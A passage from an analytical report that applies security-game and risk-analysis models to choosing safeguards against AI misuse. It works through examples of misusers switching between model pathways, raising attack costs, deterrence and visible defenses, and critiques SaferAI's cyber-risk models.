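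This partly answers the objection about common and uncommon misusers. A defender can be fairly sure that most attackers will not adapt and still do better by levelling, because leaving an attractive target open can add so much to the loss. In the AI example, levelling is better unless more than 59% of the misusers on pathway 1 would stay there. The size of the added loss varies between the examples. San Francisco was worth nearly three times the levelled loss, whereas pathway 2 is only slightly better for misusers than the levelled pathways would be.

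The rule performs worse when a very effective pathway is obscure. If the example had a fourth pathway that hardly any misuser knew about, with a success probability of 0.60, the levelling rule would spend the whole budget of 0.20 on reducing that probability to 0.40. Pathways 1 and 2 would be unchanged, and the risk would stay at about 0.37. Levelling pathways 1 and 2 instead would reduce the risk to 0.2425, provided nobody else learned of the fourth pathway. Each additional 10% of the large group who did learn of it would add 0.028 to the risk. Protecting the fourth pathway is the better choice only if about 46% or more of that group would find it.

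Misusers could move to the best remaining pathway quickly if somebody published the method, or slowly if it took rare skills to use. A worst-case calculation treats both situations alike. An analyst could leave out pathways that few people could discover, but the result would then no longer be a worst case and would depend on a judgment about what misusers will learn.

### Raising the attacker's costs

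A defense can also make attacks more expensive without making them fail more often. Azaiez and Bier (2004) derive a levelling rule for this case in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*. Their attacker sees the defenses and tries components in the order with the lowest expected cost, until the system is disabled or no options remain. The defender tries to maximize that lowest expected cost. Each unit of defensive spending adds the same amount to the cost of attacking any component and doesn't change the probability that an attack succeeds.

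Suppose an attempt on each of the three AI pathways takes 12 days of work, and a misuser tries them one after another until one succeeds. The misuser minimizes the expected work by starting with the pathway that has the lowest ratio of days to success probability. The ratios are 12 / 0.40 = 30 for pathway 1, 40 for pathway 2 and 120 for pathway 3. The misuser always attempts pathway 1, attempts pathway 2 only in the 60% of cases where pathway 1 fails, and attempts pathway 3 in the 42% of cases where both fail. The expected total is about 24 days.

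An extra day of work on pathway 1 therefore adds a full day to the misuser's expected work, while an extra day on pathway 2 adds an average of 0.6 days. The company should add work to pathway 1 until it takes 16 days, when its ratio is also 40. If the company then added another day to pathway 1 alone, the misuser would try pathway 2 first, and the expected work would rise by only 0.7 days. Adding the day to pathway 2 alone would raise it by 0.6 days. Splitting the day four to three between pathways 1 and 2, in proportion to their success probabilities, keeps the ratios equal and raises the expected work by 0.83 days.

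Azaiez and Bier's more surprising result is that when an attacker must defeat every component, such as both the classifier and account monitoring on pathway 1, the defender should first strengthen the sturdiest one, if all of them take the same resources to attack. The usual advice to fix the weakest link applies when defeating one component is enough.

This is because a misuser who is going to fail would rather find out early. The classifier stops half of attempts, and monitoring stops a fifth of those that remain. If each takes 10 days to attack, a misuser who starts with the classifier spends an expected 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 days, compared with 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 days if they could start with monitoring. The misuser therefore always faces the classifier but reaches monitoring only half the time, so extra work at the classifier adds more to the expected total. This holds until the classifier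 takes 25 days to attack, after which the company should strengthen both. Birnbaum importance also ranked the classifier above monitoring, but it measures the effect on success rather than on the attacker's workload.

Azaiez and Bier also extended their rule to systems that combine both arrangements at any number of levels, but this part of the paper turned out to be wrong. They treated each group of components as a unit that the attacker finishes before moving on, and took the order of attack from research on the cheapest way to test a machine for faults. Ünlüyurt and Boros (2009) showed in *A note on "optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"* that the testing results for such combined systems are incorrect. Boros and Unluyurt (1999) had already published counterexamples to this kind of policy in *Sequential Testing of Series-Parallel Systems of Small Depth*.

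The ordering rules for simple systems and the two levelling results that use them still hold. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that the rules also give the cheapest order for combined systems with two levels, and for those with three levels if all components are identical. The AI example has two levels, since its pathways are alternatives and each pathway is a set of steps that must all succeed. A realistic fault tree for AI misuse would often have more levels, so an analyst could not assume that the simple ordering was the cheapest for the attacker.

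In this model, a misuser who bears the higher cost of an attack succeeds as often as before, so raising the cost helps the defender only if some misusers cannot or will not bear it. Azaiez and Bier admit that their rule can be wasteful, because it may raise costs far beyond what any attacker could bear. If no misuser would spend more than a month on an attack, making it take a year is no better than making it take six weeks. They defend the approach for cases where the defender knows little about attackers' resources and has too small a budget to overshoot by much.

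The opposite problem seems more likely with AI. Azaiez and Bier note that some computer attacks cost almost nothing, and suggest that defenses against them are better modeled as lowering the probability of success. A long attack run with one of the open-weight models that the UK AI Security Institute tested cost little more than a dollar, and a tenfold increase would deter very few people.

### Protecting every pathway at once

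Levelling becomes less efficient as more pathways become level, because the company must then strengthen the defenses on all of them to achieve anything. This makes measures that cover several pathways more attractive. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) adds such measures to the problem of defending separate sites. The defender can spend money on guarding individual sites or on border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed.

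Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, write the expected damage at a site as its value multiplied by the probability that the attacker gets past each layer of protection. The attacker picks the site where this product is largest. A layer that covers every site multiplies every product by the same factor, so it lowers the maximum without changing which site is the most attractive. For the AI example, this gives:

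**Worst-case risk** = s × (highest success probability among the pathways)

Here s is the probability that an attempt gets past the shared protection. The check that stops a quarter of attempts on every pathway sets s to 0.75 and lowers the worst-case risk from 0.40 to 0.30, so its worst-case importance is 0.10, the same as that of hardening pathway 1 to 0.04.

The two measures also work well together. With both in place, the misuser's best remaining option is pathway 2, at 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. Once pathways 1 and 2 are equally likely to succeed, a shared protection that cuts the chance of success by a tenth does as much as two separate improvements that each cut one pathway's chance by a tenth. With ten equally likely pathways, it would do as much as ten separate improvements. Whether it is the better purchase still depends on its price.

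Yolmeh and colleagues point out that few real protections cover everything. Better emergency services help one region, and stricter controls at a port of entry mostly help the places nearby. A partial measure can still reduce worst-case risk as much as a complete one if it covers the options most attractive to the misuser. If the check in the AI example applied to pathways 1 and 2 but not to pathway 3, the worst-case risk would still fall to 0.30. Pathway 3 would matter only after the company had brought the other two down to 0.10.

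### The minimax model for bioterrorism

In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood proposed replacing experts' fixed probabilities with a minimax model. The National Research Council included the model as an appendix to its 2008 review of the US biological threat assessment. In the model, the government first chooses its investments. Terrorists observe them and choose the most damaging attack. The government then limits the damage with whatever its investments made available, such as stocks of vaccine. Brown and colleagues argue that terrorists can observe the investments because spending on this scale cannot be hidden from taxpayers.

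They illustrate the model with three investment options and three possible attacks. The numbers are invented and show expected damage before any emergency response.

| Investment | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option A | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Option B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Option C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
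| B and C | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If each attack had a fixed probability of one third, option A alone would reduce expected damage by 2.7 at a cost of 2, which is better value than B or C. But A alone does not reduce the worst-case damage, because attack 1 still does damage of 10. The best plan for a budget of 5 still includes A, because adding it to B lowers the worst case from 8 to 5. A's importance is therefore 0 or 3 depending on what else the government has bought, just as the importance of hardening pathway 2 was 0 or 0.20.

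The emergency response follows the levelling rule too. With a budget of 3, the government buys option B, which leaves attack 2 as the worst, with damage of 8, and attack 3 next, with 7. Option B also allows two responses, one that reduces the damage from either attack by 1 and one that reduces the damage from attack 2 by 2 but doesn't affect attack 3. Splitting effort equally between them reduces the damage from either attack to 6.5. Brown and colleagues call their model conservative because it assumes the government must divide its effort without knowing which attack has occurred. If the government could identify the attack first, it could limit the damage to 6.

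For the same reason, the order of moves can matter a great deal. Brown and colleagues contrast roadblocks, which work against a truck whichever pathogen it carries, with a vaccine that works against only one pathogen. A government loses little by setting up roadblocks before it knows which pathogen the terrorists have chosen, but it would be foolish to use the vaccine that early. An AI company is in a similar position if it keeps some investigators free to respond to whatever misuse appears.

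They also consider secrecy. If a hidden capability would not change which attack is most damaging, they see no reason to hide it and would advertise it, hoping to deter attackers. If it would change the ranking, they suspect hiding it is better, because attackers may then choose an option the defender is well prepared for.

Brown and colleagues base their confidence in such models on more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure by officers and staff at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Those studies show that analysts can build and solve the models for real systems, but not that attackers behave as the models predict. Hausken and colleagues still described empirical validation as a challenge in 2025.

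### Pathways missing from the list

A worst-case calculation depends on a complete list of pathways. Suppose the company levels pathways 1 and 2 at a success probability of 0.25 but overlooks another pathway, open to everyone, with a success probability of 0.35. It would report that the worst-case risk had fallen by 0.15, when it had fallen by only 0.05. Fault trees with fixed shares also leave out unknown pathways, but the error is limited by how many misusers currently use them. In a worst-case calculation, one omitted pathway can cancel most of the benefit, and the resulting error always makes the defenses look better than they are.

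Errors in the estimates, by contrast, tend to make the worst-case risk look too high. If three pathways all succeed with probability 0.30, and an analyst's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, the highest estimate will be 0.35 seven times out of eight. The analyst will then usually spend the first part of the budget on a pathway that is no more dangerous than the others.

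An AI company could extend the list by adapting the method that Brown and colleagues use to solve large models. The computer proposes a defense, finds the most damaging attack against it, and adds that attack to the set that the next defense must withstand. In their example, it starts with no defense, tries options B and C, and settles on A and B in the third round. They compare this to a war game in which two teams play repeatedly until neither can improve. The company could use human testers instead, who would look for the best way around each new set of safeguards before it spent more money. Unlike the computer, which can prove that it has found the best attack in its model, the testers could only report the best one they had found so far.

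## Importance when the misuser's aims and willingness to give up are uncertain

The levelling rule assumes that every misuser wants the pathway with the highest chance of success. Misusers may also care about publicity, effort or the risk of arrest, and the company may not know how much each matters to them. Some may decide no pathway is worth trying. Bier's model of target selection, which produced the example of the 99-storey buildings, allows for both kinds of uncertainty.

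### An attacker with unknown preferences

In Bier's model, a defender faces one attacker who can attack a single target.

1. The defender divides its resources among the targets, which sets the probability p that an attack on each one would succeed.
2. The attacker sees these probabilities.
3. The attacker places a value a on success at each target and attacks the one with the highest a × p. A failed attack is worth nothing.
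4. If the attack succeeds, the defender suffers a loss, which can differ from a.

The defender knows its own losses but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values. Terrorists might, for example, prefer a famous landmark to a building where more people would die. The defender can therefore assign each target only a probability of attack, even though the attacker doesn't choose at random. With two targets, that probability depends only on the ratio of the two values of p, so halving both would not change the attacker's choice.

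An analyst using this model can define a safeguard's importance as the fall in expected loss after the attacker has chosen again. This has two parts:

**Gain** = direct effect − displacement effect

The direct effect is the gain if no misuser changed their choice, which is the fixed-share prediction. The displacement effect is the harm that misusers add by choosing differently, calculated with the new success probabilities. In the AI example, reducing pathway 1's success probability to 0.04 has a direct effect of 0.288. The displacement effect is 0.208 if everyone on pathway 1 moves to pathway 2.

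### How a pathway can be too secure

Bier finds, surprisingly, that a defender may prefer a target to be less secure, even if more security would cost nothing. A simplified version of the AI example shows why. Suppose misusers can choose only between pathway 1 and pathway 2, and pathway 2 succeeds with probability 0.30. The value each misuser places on success is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently for each pathway. Every success does the same harm.

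| Success probability on pathway 1 | Share of misusers choosing it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 62.5% | 0.363 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.300 |
| 0.15 | 25% | 0.263 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 0.283 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.300 |

The risk is lowest when attempts on pathway 1 succeed with probability 0.15. At that point, only people who value success on pathway 1 more than twice as highly as success on pathway 2 still use it, and they usually fail. Hardening pathway 1 further sends them to pathway 2, where they succeed twice as often.

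In the model, every target has such a point, however valuable the target is. When p is close to zero, few attackers choose the target and almost none succeed, so hardening it further has only a tiny direct effect. But each attacker who leaves is much more likely to succeed elsewhere. Bier concludes that a defender who can't improve a weak target may do better to waste money than to spend it on a strong one, and that occasional small attacks may signal a successful strategy. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) extends the analysis to attackers with unknown resources and identifies conditions under which a defender prefers to invest less even though attacks on both targets become more likely to succeed.

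The result holds only if some misusers like the secure target enough to accept poor odds. If misusers cared only about success, hardening pathway 1 until its chance of success fell below 0.30 would neither help nor do harm. Check Point found that forum members kept using commercial models despite bans, which suggests that some misusers have such preferences but doesn't show how strong they are.

A company that counts only the harm done through its own model would harden it too much. Reducing the success probability on pathway 1 from 0.15 to zero removes 0.0375 of risk there and adds 0.075 on pathway 2. Bier finds that separate owners of targets generally spend more on defense than a single authority would, because each ignores the risk it pushes onto the others. Separate owners may spend too little on other defenses, such as protection against computer viruses, because protecting one computer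 can also protect those it would have infected.

### When one pathway does more harm

Hardening can also backfire when misusers care only about success, if some pathways lead to more harm than others. Suppose each success with an open-weight model does twice as much harm as a success on pathway 1 or 3, perhaps because no provider can notice the attack and interrupt it. Expected harm before any hardening is then 0.32 + 2 × 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.415.

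The company hardens pathway 1 to 0.04. With fixed shares, expected harm would fall to 0.127. But if the 80% on pathway 1 move to pathway 2, expected harm is 0.95 × 0.30 × 2 + 0.005 = 0.575. The direct effect is still 0.288, but the displacement effect is now 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.448, so hardening pathway 1 raises expected harm by 0.16.

Hardening pathway 1 this far increases expected harm if more than 64% of its users switch to pathway 2. If all of them switch, it increases expected harm whenever a success on pathway 2 is more than a third worse than one on pathway 1. The company could avoid this by stopping just above 0.30, where misusers still do better on pathway 1 and expected harm is about 0.335.

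The company could also start with pathway 2, if it has a way to harden it. Hardening pathway 2 to 0.03 would send its current users to pathway 3 and reduce expected harm to 0.34. Hardening pathway 1 with the classifier upgrade would then reduce expected harm to 0.10, because pathway 3 would be the best one left for misusers. The upgrade therefore increases expected harm by 0.16 if the company makes it first and reduces it by 0.24 if the company makes it second.

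None of this would happen if misusers wanted to do as much harm as possible. They would already be on pathway 2, which offers 0.60 in expected harm compared with 0.40 on pathway 1. Expected harm would be 0.575 both before and after the classifier improved. In general, if an attacker and a defender value targets identically, the attacker chooses the option with the most expected harm, and strengthening a defense can never raise that maximum. The danger comes from misusers who currently use the less harmful pathway because their aims differ from what the company fears.

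### Attackers who may do nothing

In the simplest form of the model, the attacker always attacks something. Bier adds an opportunity cost, K, which is what the attacker gives up by attacking. It can include the resources an attack needs, the expected punishment, or the value of attacking someone else. The attacker attacks only if the best available a × p exceeds K. Making a target more secure may then lead attackers to choose other targets or give up.

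A higher K can either raise or lower the best level of defense, so a defender shouldn't always spend more when attackers can be deterred. Suppose a single pathway has a success probability of 0.40, and each success does one unit of harm. Reducing the success probability by 0.01 costs the company 0.015 in the same units, so hardening isn't worthwhile unless it deters the misuser. The misuser gives up when the success probability is at or below a threshold that rises with K.

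| Misuser's threshold | Best reduction in success probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | Deterrence would cost 0.525 and prevent only 0.40 of harm |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | Deterrence costs 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Deterrence costs 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0 | The misuser already makes no attempt |

Bier uses this result to explain why the United States spent much more on defense after September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda turned out to have a lower opportunity cost than people had believed. Bier also uses it to explain why countries spend little on defending themselves against allies. Defenders can also raise K directly, by retaliating or by giving potential attackers something to lose. This may work better than hardening when there are too many targets to protect.

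When misusers may give up, the fixed-share calculation can err in the opposite direction. Suppose again that all successes do equal harm, and that the 80% and the 15% in the AI example give up if no pathway open to them succeeds more than one time in five. The remaining 5% keep trying pathway 3 regardless. The table shows the residual risk after the company hardens pathway 1 to 0.04, pathway 2 to 0.03, or both.

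| Hardened pathways | Fixed shares | Switching, nobody gives up | Switching or giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.3295 | 0.340 | 0.325 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0415 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

If the company hardens only pathway 1, misusers who relied on it still have a 30% chance of success with an open-weight model, so nobody gives up. If it hardens both pathways, the best remaining chance is 10%, and 95% of misusers make no attempt. The fixed-share calculation gives a risk of 0.0415 because it assumes these misusers keep trying and occasionally succeed. The direct effect is 0.3285, and the displacement effect is −0.0365 because giving up reduces harm.

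Together, the two improvements reduce the risk by 0.365, almost three times the sum of their separate reductions, 0.08 and 0.045. Reducing both pathways to exactly 0.20 would have the same effect as hardening them to 0.04 and 0.03. But if the company stopped at 0.21, everyone would keep trying and the risk would be about 0.20. This sharp jump comes from giving all these misusers the same threshold for giving up. If some never gave up, at least 62% of the 95% would have to give up for hardening both pathways to bring the risk down to the fixed-share prediction or below.

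### Why a defender may want to be watched

In the version of the AI example where hardening pathway 1 below 0.15 backfires, the company needs misusers to know that the pathway still works some of the time. If they could not see its defenses, the company would be tempted to harden pathway 1 to zero, since this would stop the misusers still using it without driving them away. Misusers would expect this and go to pathway 2, so the risk would be 0.30. With visible defenses, the company can hold pathway 1 at 0.15, and the risk is 0.263.

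The same reasoning explains Bier's general result that defenders do at least as well when attackers can see their defenses. A defender whose defenses are visible could still choose the ones it would have chosen in secret, and an attacker who had correctly guessed them would respond in the same way. The defender may also find a better option, such as visibly strengthening defenses at the most valuable targets so that attackers choose less damaging ones or decide not to attack.

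Secrecy can still help the defender in some cases. Air marshals cannot be spread evenly over every flight, so hiding which flights carry them protects the others too, just as hiding a single indivisible upgrade helped the company in the minimax example. An attacker who doesn't know which targets are valuable may learn this from what the defender protects, or may fall for a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to look valuable. A defender who has spent money in the wrong places also has good reason to hide it. Bier had not analyzed these exceptions formally. For an AI company, the result supports letting misusers know how often attempts fail, which is all the attacker in the model needs to see, but not publishing how a classifier works, since that could help misusers defeat it.

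### Misusers who adapt only partly

Some misusers may respond to a new safeguard while others carry on as before. Shan and Zhuang represent this with a probability q that the attacker is strategic. A strategic attacker sees the defenses and picks the target with the largest expected loss. Otherwise, the attacker chooses according to fixed probabilities.

**Expected loss** = q × (largest expected loss at any target) + (1 − q) × (average expected loss under the fixed probabilities)

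Setting q to 0 gives the fixed-share calculation, and setting it to 1 gives the minimax one. In the example of 47 US urban areas, with q at 0.5, the best plan spends about $323 million on New York, $195 million on Chicago, and most of the rest on San Francisco, Washington and Los Angeles. Its expected loss is $20.5 million, compared with $20.9 million for the levelled plan and about $32 million for the plan that protects only New York and Chicago. In this example, knowing q exactly therefore helps a defender who relies on fixed probabilities a great deal, but adds little for one who already levels.

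In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, Nikoofal and Gümüs found that a defender generally gains more from learning whether an attacker responds to defenses than from learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. Both facts lose their value when the defender's budget is large enough. But the model assumes that strategic attackers value targets exactly as the defender does, so it doesn't cover strategic misusers with different aims, who caused the problem in the case of unequal harm.

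Nikoofal and Gümüs suggest that the September 11 attackers may have ignored defenses, since New York and Boston were among the top recipients of homeland security grants between 2000 and 2008. This is weak evidence because most of that period came after the attacks, and the grants may have been a response to them.

A misuser can also respond to defenses but make mistakes. Quantal response models describe this with a single number, λ. The misuser chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(λ × U), where U is the option's value to the misuser. When λ = 0, all options are equally likely, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the best response. If U is the chance of success and λ = 10, a pathway whose chance of success is 0.10 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

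In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) applied this to a defender who places decoys on a computer network and found that a moderately confused attacker did the most damage. This can happen when the attacker's aims differ from the defender's losses. In the AI example with unequal harm, a misuser who can use any pathway causes an expected harm of 0.40 by always choosing the pathway most likely to succeed, and 0.37 by choosing at random. With λ = 10, the expected harm is 0.44, because the misuser sometimes chooses the more harmful pathway 2 but seldom the ineffective pathway 3.

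Confused attackers also cause problems for defenses that leave several options equally attractive. Many models of security assume that an indifferent attacker will choose the option the defender prefers. If the company in that example hardened pathway 1 to exactly 0.30, expected harm would be 0.335 under this assumption. If half of the 80% chose pathway 2 instead, expected harm would be 0.455. Rahman and colleagues found that planning for quantal response improved the defender's results by 46% to 175% across 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. The attackers were simulated, so the results show how the plans perform when their assumptions are wrong, but not how often real attackers make mistakes.

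In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues contrast behavioral models of the attacker with robust optimization, which avoids modeling the attacker's decisions. Rahman and colleagues say robust optimization can do better when the behavioral model has the wrong parameters.

### Simulating the misuser's decision

Adversarial risk analysis combines these kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how an analyst on the defender's side lists the attacker's options and puts a probability distribution on each thing the defender doesn't know, such as the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs about what will work. A computer then draws thousands of possible attackers from these distributions and finds each one's best choice under a given defense. If 30%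 of them choose a certain attack, its probability is 0.30. The analyst repeats this for every defense to find the one with the lowest expected loss.

This method produces attack probabilities that change with the defenses, which critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment had asked for. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses it to choose security controls for a system that faces both accidents and deliberate attacks. The paper assigns ordinary probabilities to accidents and simulates a decision maker only for attacks.

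In the AI example, the company might not know how low misusers' chances of success must fall before they give up. It does know that they find their present chances worth taking, so it could treat each misuser's threshold as equally likely to be anywhere between zero and their present chance. If it cuts the chance of success on pathway 1 to 0.04, the best chance available to the 80% falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Three-quarters of them would have thresholds below 0.30 and move to pathway 2, and the rest would give up. The risk would be 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.23, a reduction of 0.14.

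The check that stops a quarter of attempts on every pathway would also make a quarter of misusers give up. The risk would fall from 0.37 to about 0.21 (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.37), a reduction of 0.16. Either measure reduces the risk by nearly twice as much when misusers may give up, and the check still reduces it slightly more.

An analyst can also be unsure how misusers make decisions. Banks and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each possibility, for instance one-third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't reason about the defender, and one who reasons one step ahead. If the AI company thinks misusers might stay on their old pathways and never give up, it should prefer the hardened classifier unless it puts the probability that they adapt above about 90%.

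When the attacker sees the defense before acting, adversarial risk analysis gives the same answer as a game in which the defender has a probability distribution over types of attacker. Bier's model is such a game. The two approaches can differ if each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, because the analyst must then also model what the attacker believes about the defender, and perhaps what the attacker thinks the defender believes. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that every version takes significant effort and that the attacker's choice is the hardest part to estimate.

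An analyst can obtain the distributions by asking experts for rankings instead of numbers. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) have experts name the most and least attractive of ten US urban areas. They calculate which weights on features such as population and property loss would reproduce those rankings. They also include an unobserved feature to represent anything that matters to the attacker but the defender hasn't thought of. For one expert, the weight on this feature fell from 40% to 18% after Wang and Bier added data on air departures and bridge traffic. A large weight is therefore a sign that the model is missing something. The experts were hypothetical, so the exercise shows that the calculation works but not that real experts understand attackers.

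### Defensibility

Sometimes the analysis shows that no affordable improvement helps much. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose a measure for this called defensibility:

**Defensibility** = (value left after an attack with the defense − value left without it) / value before any attack

They illustrate defensibility with ten cities whose expected property losses from terrorism total $719 million. The attacker strikes one city, and a defended city suffers no damage. With no defense, an attacker who wants to do the most damage strikes New York and destroys $413 million in property. If the defender protects New York, the attacker strikes Chicago instead and destroys $115 million. Protecting New York thus saves $298 million of the $719 million total, so defensibility is 298 / 719, or 41%.

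Averaged over all numbers of defended cities from one to ten, defensibility is 53% against the intelligent attacker and less than 9% against one who picks cities at random. This gap doesn't show that intelligent attackers are much easier to defend against, because a random attack destroys only a tenth of the total value on average, so no defense could save more than 10%. As a share of the damage that would otherwise occur, the defenses prevent about 93% against the intelligent attacker and 88% against the random one.

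The comparison changes when there are many similar targets. With ten similar invented targets, average defensibility is 2.5% against the optimal attacker and 5.9% against the random one, which correspond to preventing about 22% and 59% of the damage. The optimal attacker moves to another target nearly as good, whereas a random attacker may still strike a defended one.

Differences in aims reduce defensibility too. In another example, the defender wants to protect airports with many departures, while the attacker prefers cities with large populations. The defender protects Chicago first, but the attacker would have chosen Los Angeles even without that protection. Average defensibility is about 5%, compared with 11% if both sides had ranked the airports by departures.

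Bier and Gutfraind recommend looking for alternatives such as deterrence or emergency response when defensibility is low. An AI company could use defensibility to choose between safeguards against two kinds of harm that are hard to compare, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, if they are about equally serious and misusers would not switch between them.

### What an AI company would need to know

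All these methods need the success probability on each pathway, but they differ in what else the analyst has to know about misusers.

| Method | Further information about misusers |
|---|---|
| Bier's model | How much they value success on each pathway, and what makes an attempt not worth the cost |
| Partly strategic attackers | What share of them adapt, and what the others do |
| Quantal response | How reliably they choose the best option |
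| Adversarial risk analysis | Their aims, resources, beliefs and ways of deciding |
| Defensibility | How they choose targets, and the harm each target could suffer |

Success probabilities are the easiest of these to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compiles developers' figures for how often prompt injection (inputs designed to get around safeguards) succeeded against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. These figures measure how often a safeguard fails, which is only one step on a pathway to harm. The report also cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, so old figures may be too low.

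*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing willingness to give up with a "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how much time novices with less than $30,000 would spend on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the analyst adds this delay to the time an attack would take without them. If an attack took four weeks and the safeguards added three, a novice prepared to spend five weeks would run out of time. But the analysis fixes the number of attempts per year and includes only one pathway, so it leaves out people who would give up before starting or move to an open-weight model.

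Clymer and colleagues would obtain the distribution by surveying experts on the threat, and they describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Surveys could also cover misusers' aims. For example, analysts of criminal forums could rank pathways in the way Wang and Bier suggest. These rankings would be judgments, but observed behavior can test them. If most misusers use pathway 1 although pathway 2 would do more expected harm, they are probably not trying to do as much harm as possible, or they don't know what pathway 2 can do.

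The share of misusers who adapt is harder to estimate because a provider cannot track people after they leave, as the records of banned accounts showed. But the provider does not always need a precise figure. Before hardening pathway 1, it only needs to know whether the misusers there would give up if their chance of success were 30%.

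## How AI misuse risk models and safeguard tests treat adaptation

Existing models of AI misuse include only some of the ways misusers can respond to a safeguard. In December 2025, the research organization SaferAI published two linked reports: the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). The second report applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from hobbyists' phishing emails to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the method's four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every required step succeeds, and the damage per success.

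SaferAI's researchers first estimated each factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked experts how the factors would change if an AI model could solve a hacking task of a given difficulty.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, discussed the 50 estimates with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, where their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, which include the factors that would change if misusers gave up or moved elsewhere.

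### Attackers with full access

None of the four factors changes when a safeguard is added. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. This nearly worst-case assumption suits an estimate of how much damage capable AI could do, but it gives every safeguard on an AI model a value of zero.

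The cyber report's suggested remedy is to multiply the damage by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It adds that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model. That is true of harm done through that model, but total harm depends on access to any model that is equally useful to the attacker. If one of those models is open-weight, the access probability stays at 1 however good one company's classifier becomes.

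In these models, the number of attackers can rise as AI improves, because experts may expect easier attacks to attract newcomers. But the methodology paper does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, even though Murray and colleagues would expect more people to try when success is more likely. This omission can make a defense look less useful than it is. If halving the probability of success also halved the number of attackers, expected damage would fall by three-quarters instead of half.

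Attackers cannot move between the nine scenarios either, because the experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each. Within a scenario, the methodology paper allows for alternatives. Besides the usual OR gate, it has a CHOICE gate for options that exclude each other, for instance because using one would expose the attacker. The result depends heavily on how the analyst fills in the CHOICE gate. Suppose an attacker has two options with success probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, and the defender reduces the first to 0.04.

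| How the analyst combines the options | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate: the attacker can try both | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| CHOICE gate: half of attackers always use each option | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| CHOICE gate: every attacker uses the better option | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Only the last row includes switching. The cyber report leaves out multiple attack paths, which keeps the number of estimates manageable but means it mostly doesn't cover switching.

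The researchers acknowledge that their models leave out defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also warn that criminals and defenders constantly adapt to each other. For example, the Cl0p ransomware group used to encrypt victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. The researchers propose to keep updating and replacing the models, but this corrects the models only after attackers have adapted.

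### Bottlenecks and priorities

Both reports present risk models as a guide to where defenders should spend their money. The methodology paper is meant to reveal bottlenecks, the steps that hold an attack back. If a single AI ability makes one or more whole pathways possible, defenders can concentrate on it.

Within one pathway, it makes sense to focus safeguards on the hardest step. Suppose an attack has three steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, giving an overall probability of 0.09. Reducing the hardest step from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the overall probability to 0.045, while reducing the easiest from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it only to 0.08. Birnbaum importance ranks the steps the same way. But attackers may avoid the hardest step by taking another pathway, so a bottleneck that several pathways share is a better target.

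The cyber report also uses Shapley values, which divide credit among factors that work together, to calculate how much each contributes to the increase in damage from AI. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the probability of success, the probability of success would get two-thirds of the credit. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios.

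These shares show where AI has helped attackers, which may not be where a defense would help most. When damage is calculated by multiplying factors together, halving any factor halves the damage, whether or not AI had raised that factor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help with relative judgments, such as which risks to prioritize. That is reasonable if the errors affect all the options alike, but displacement affects some options more than others.

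### Restricting access to one model

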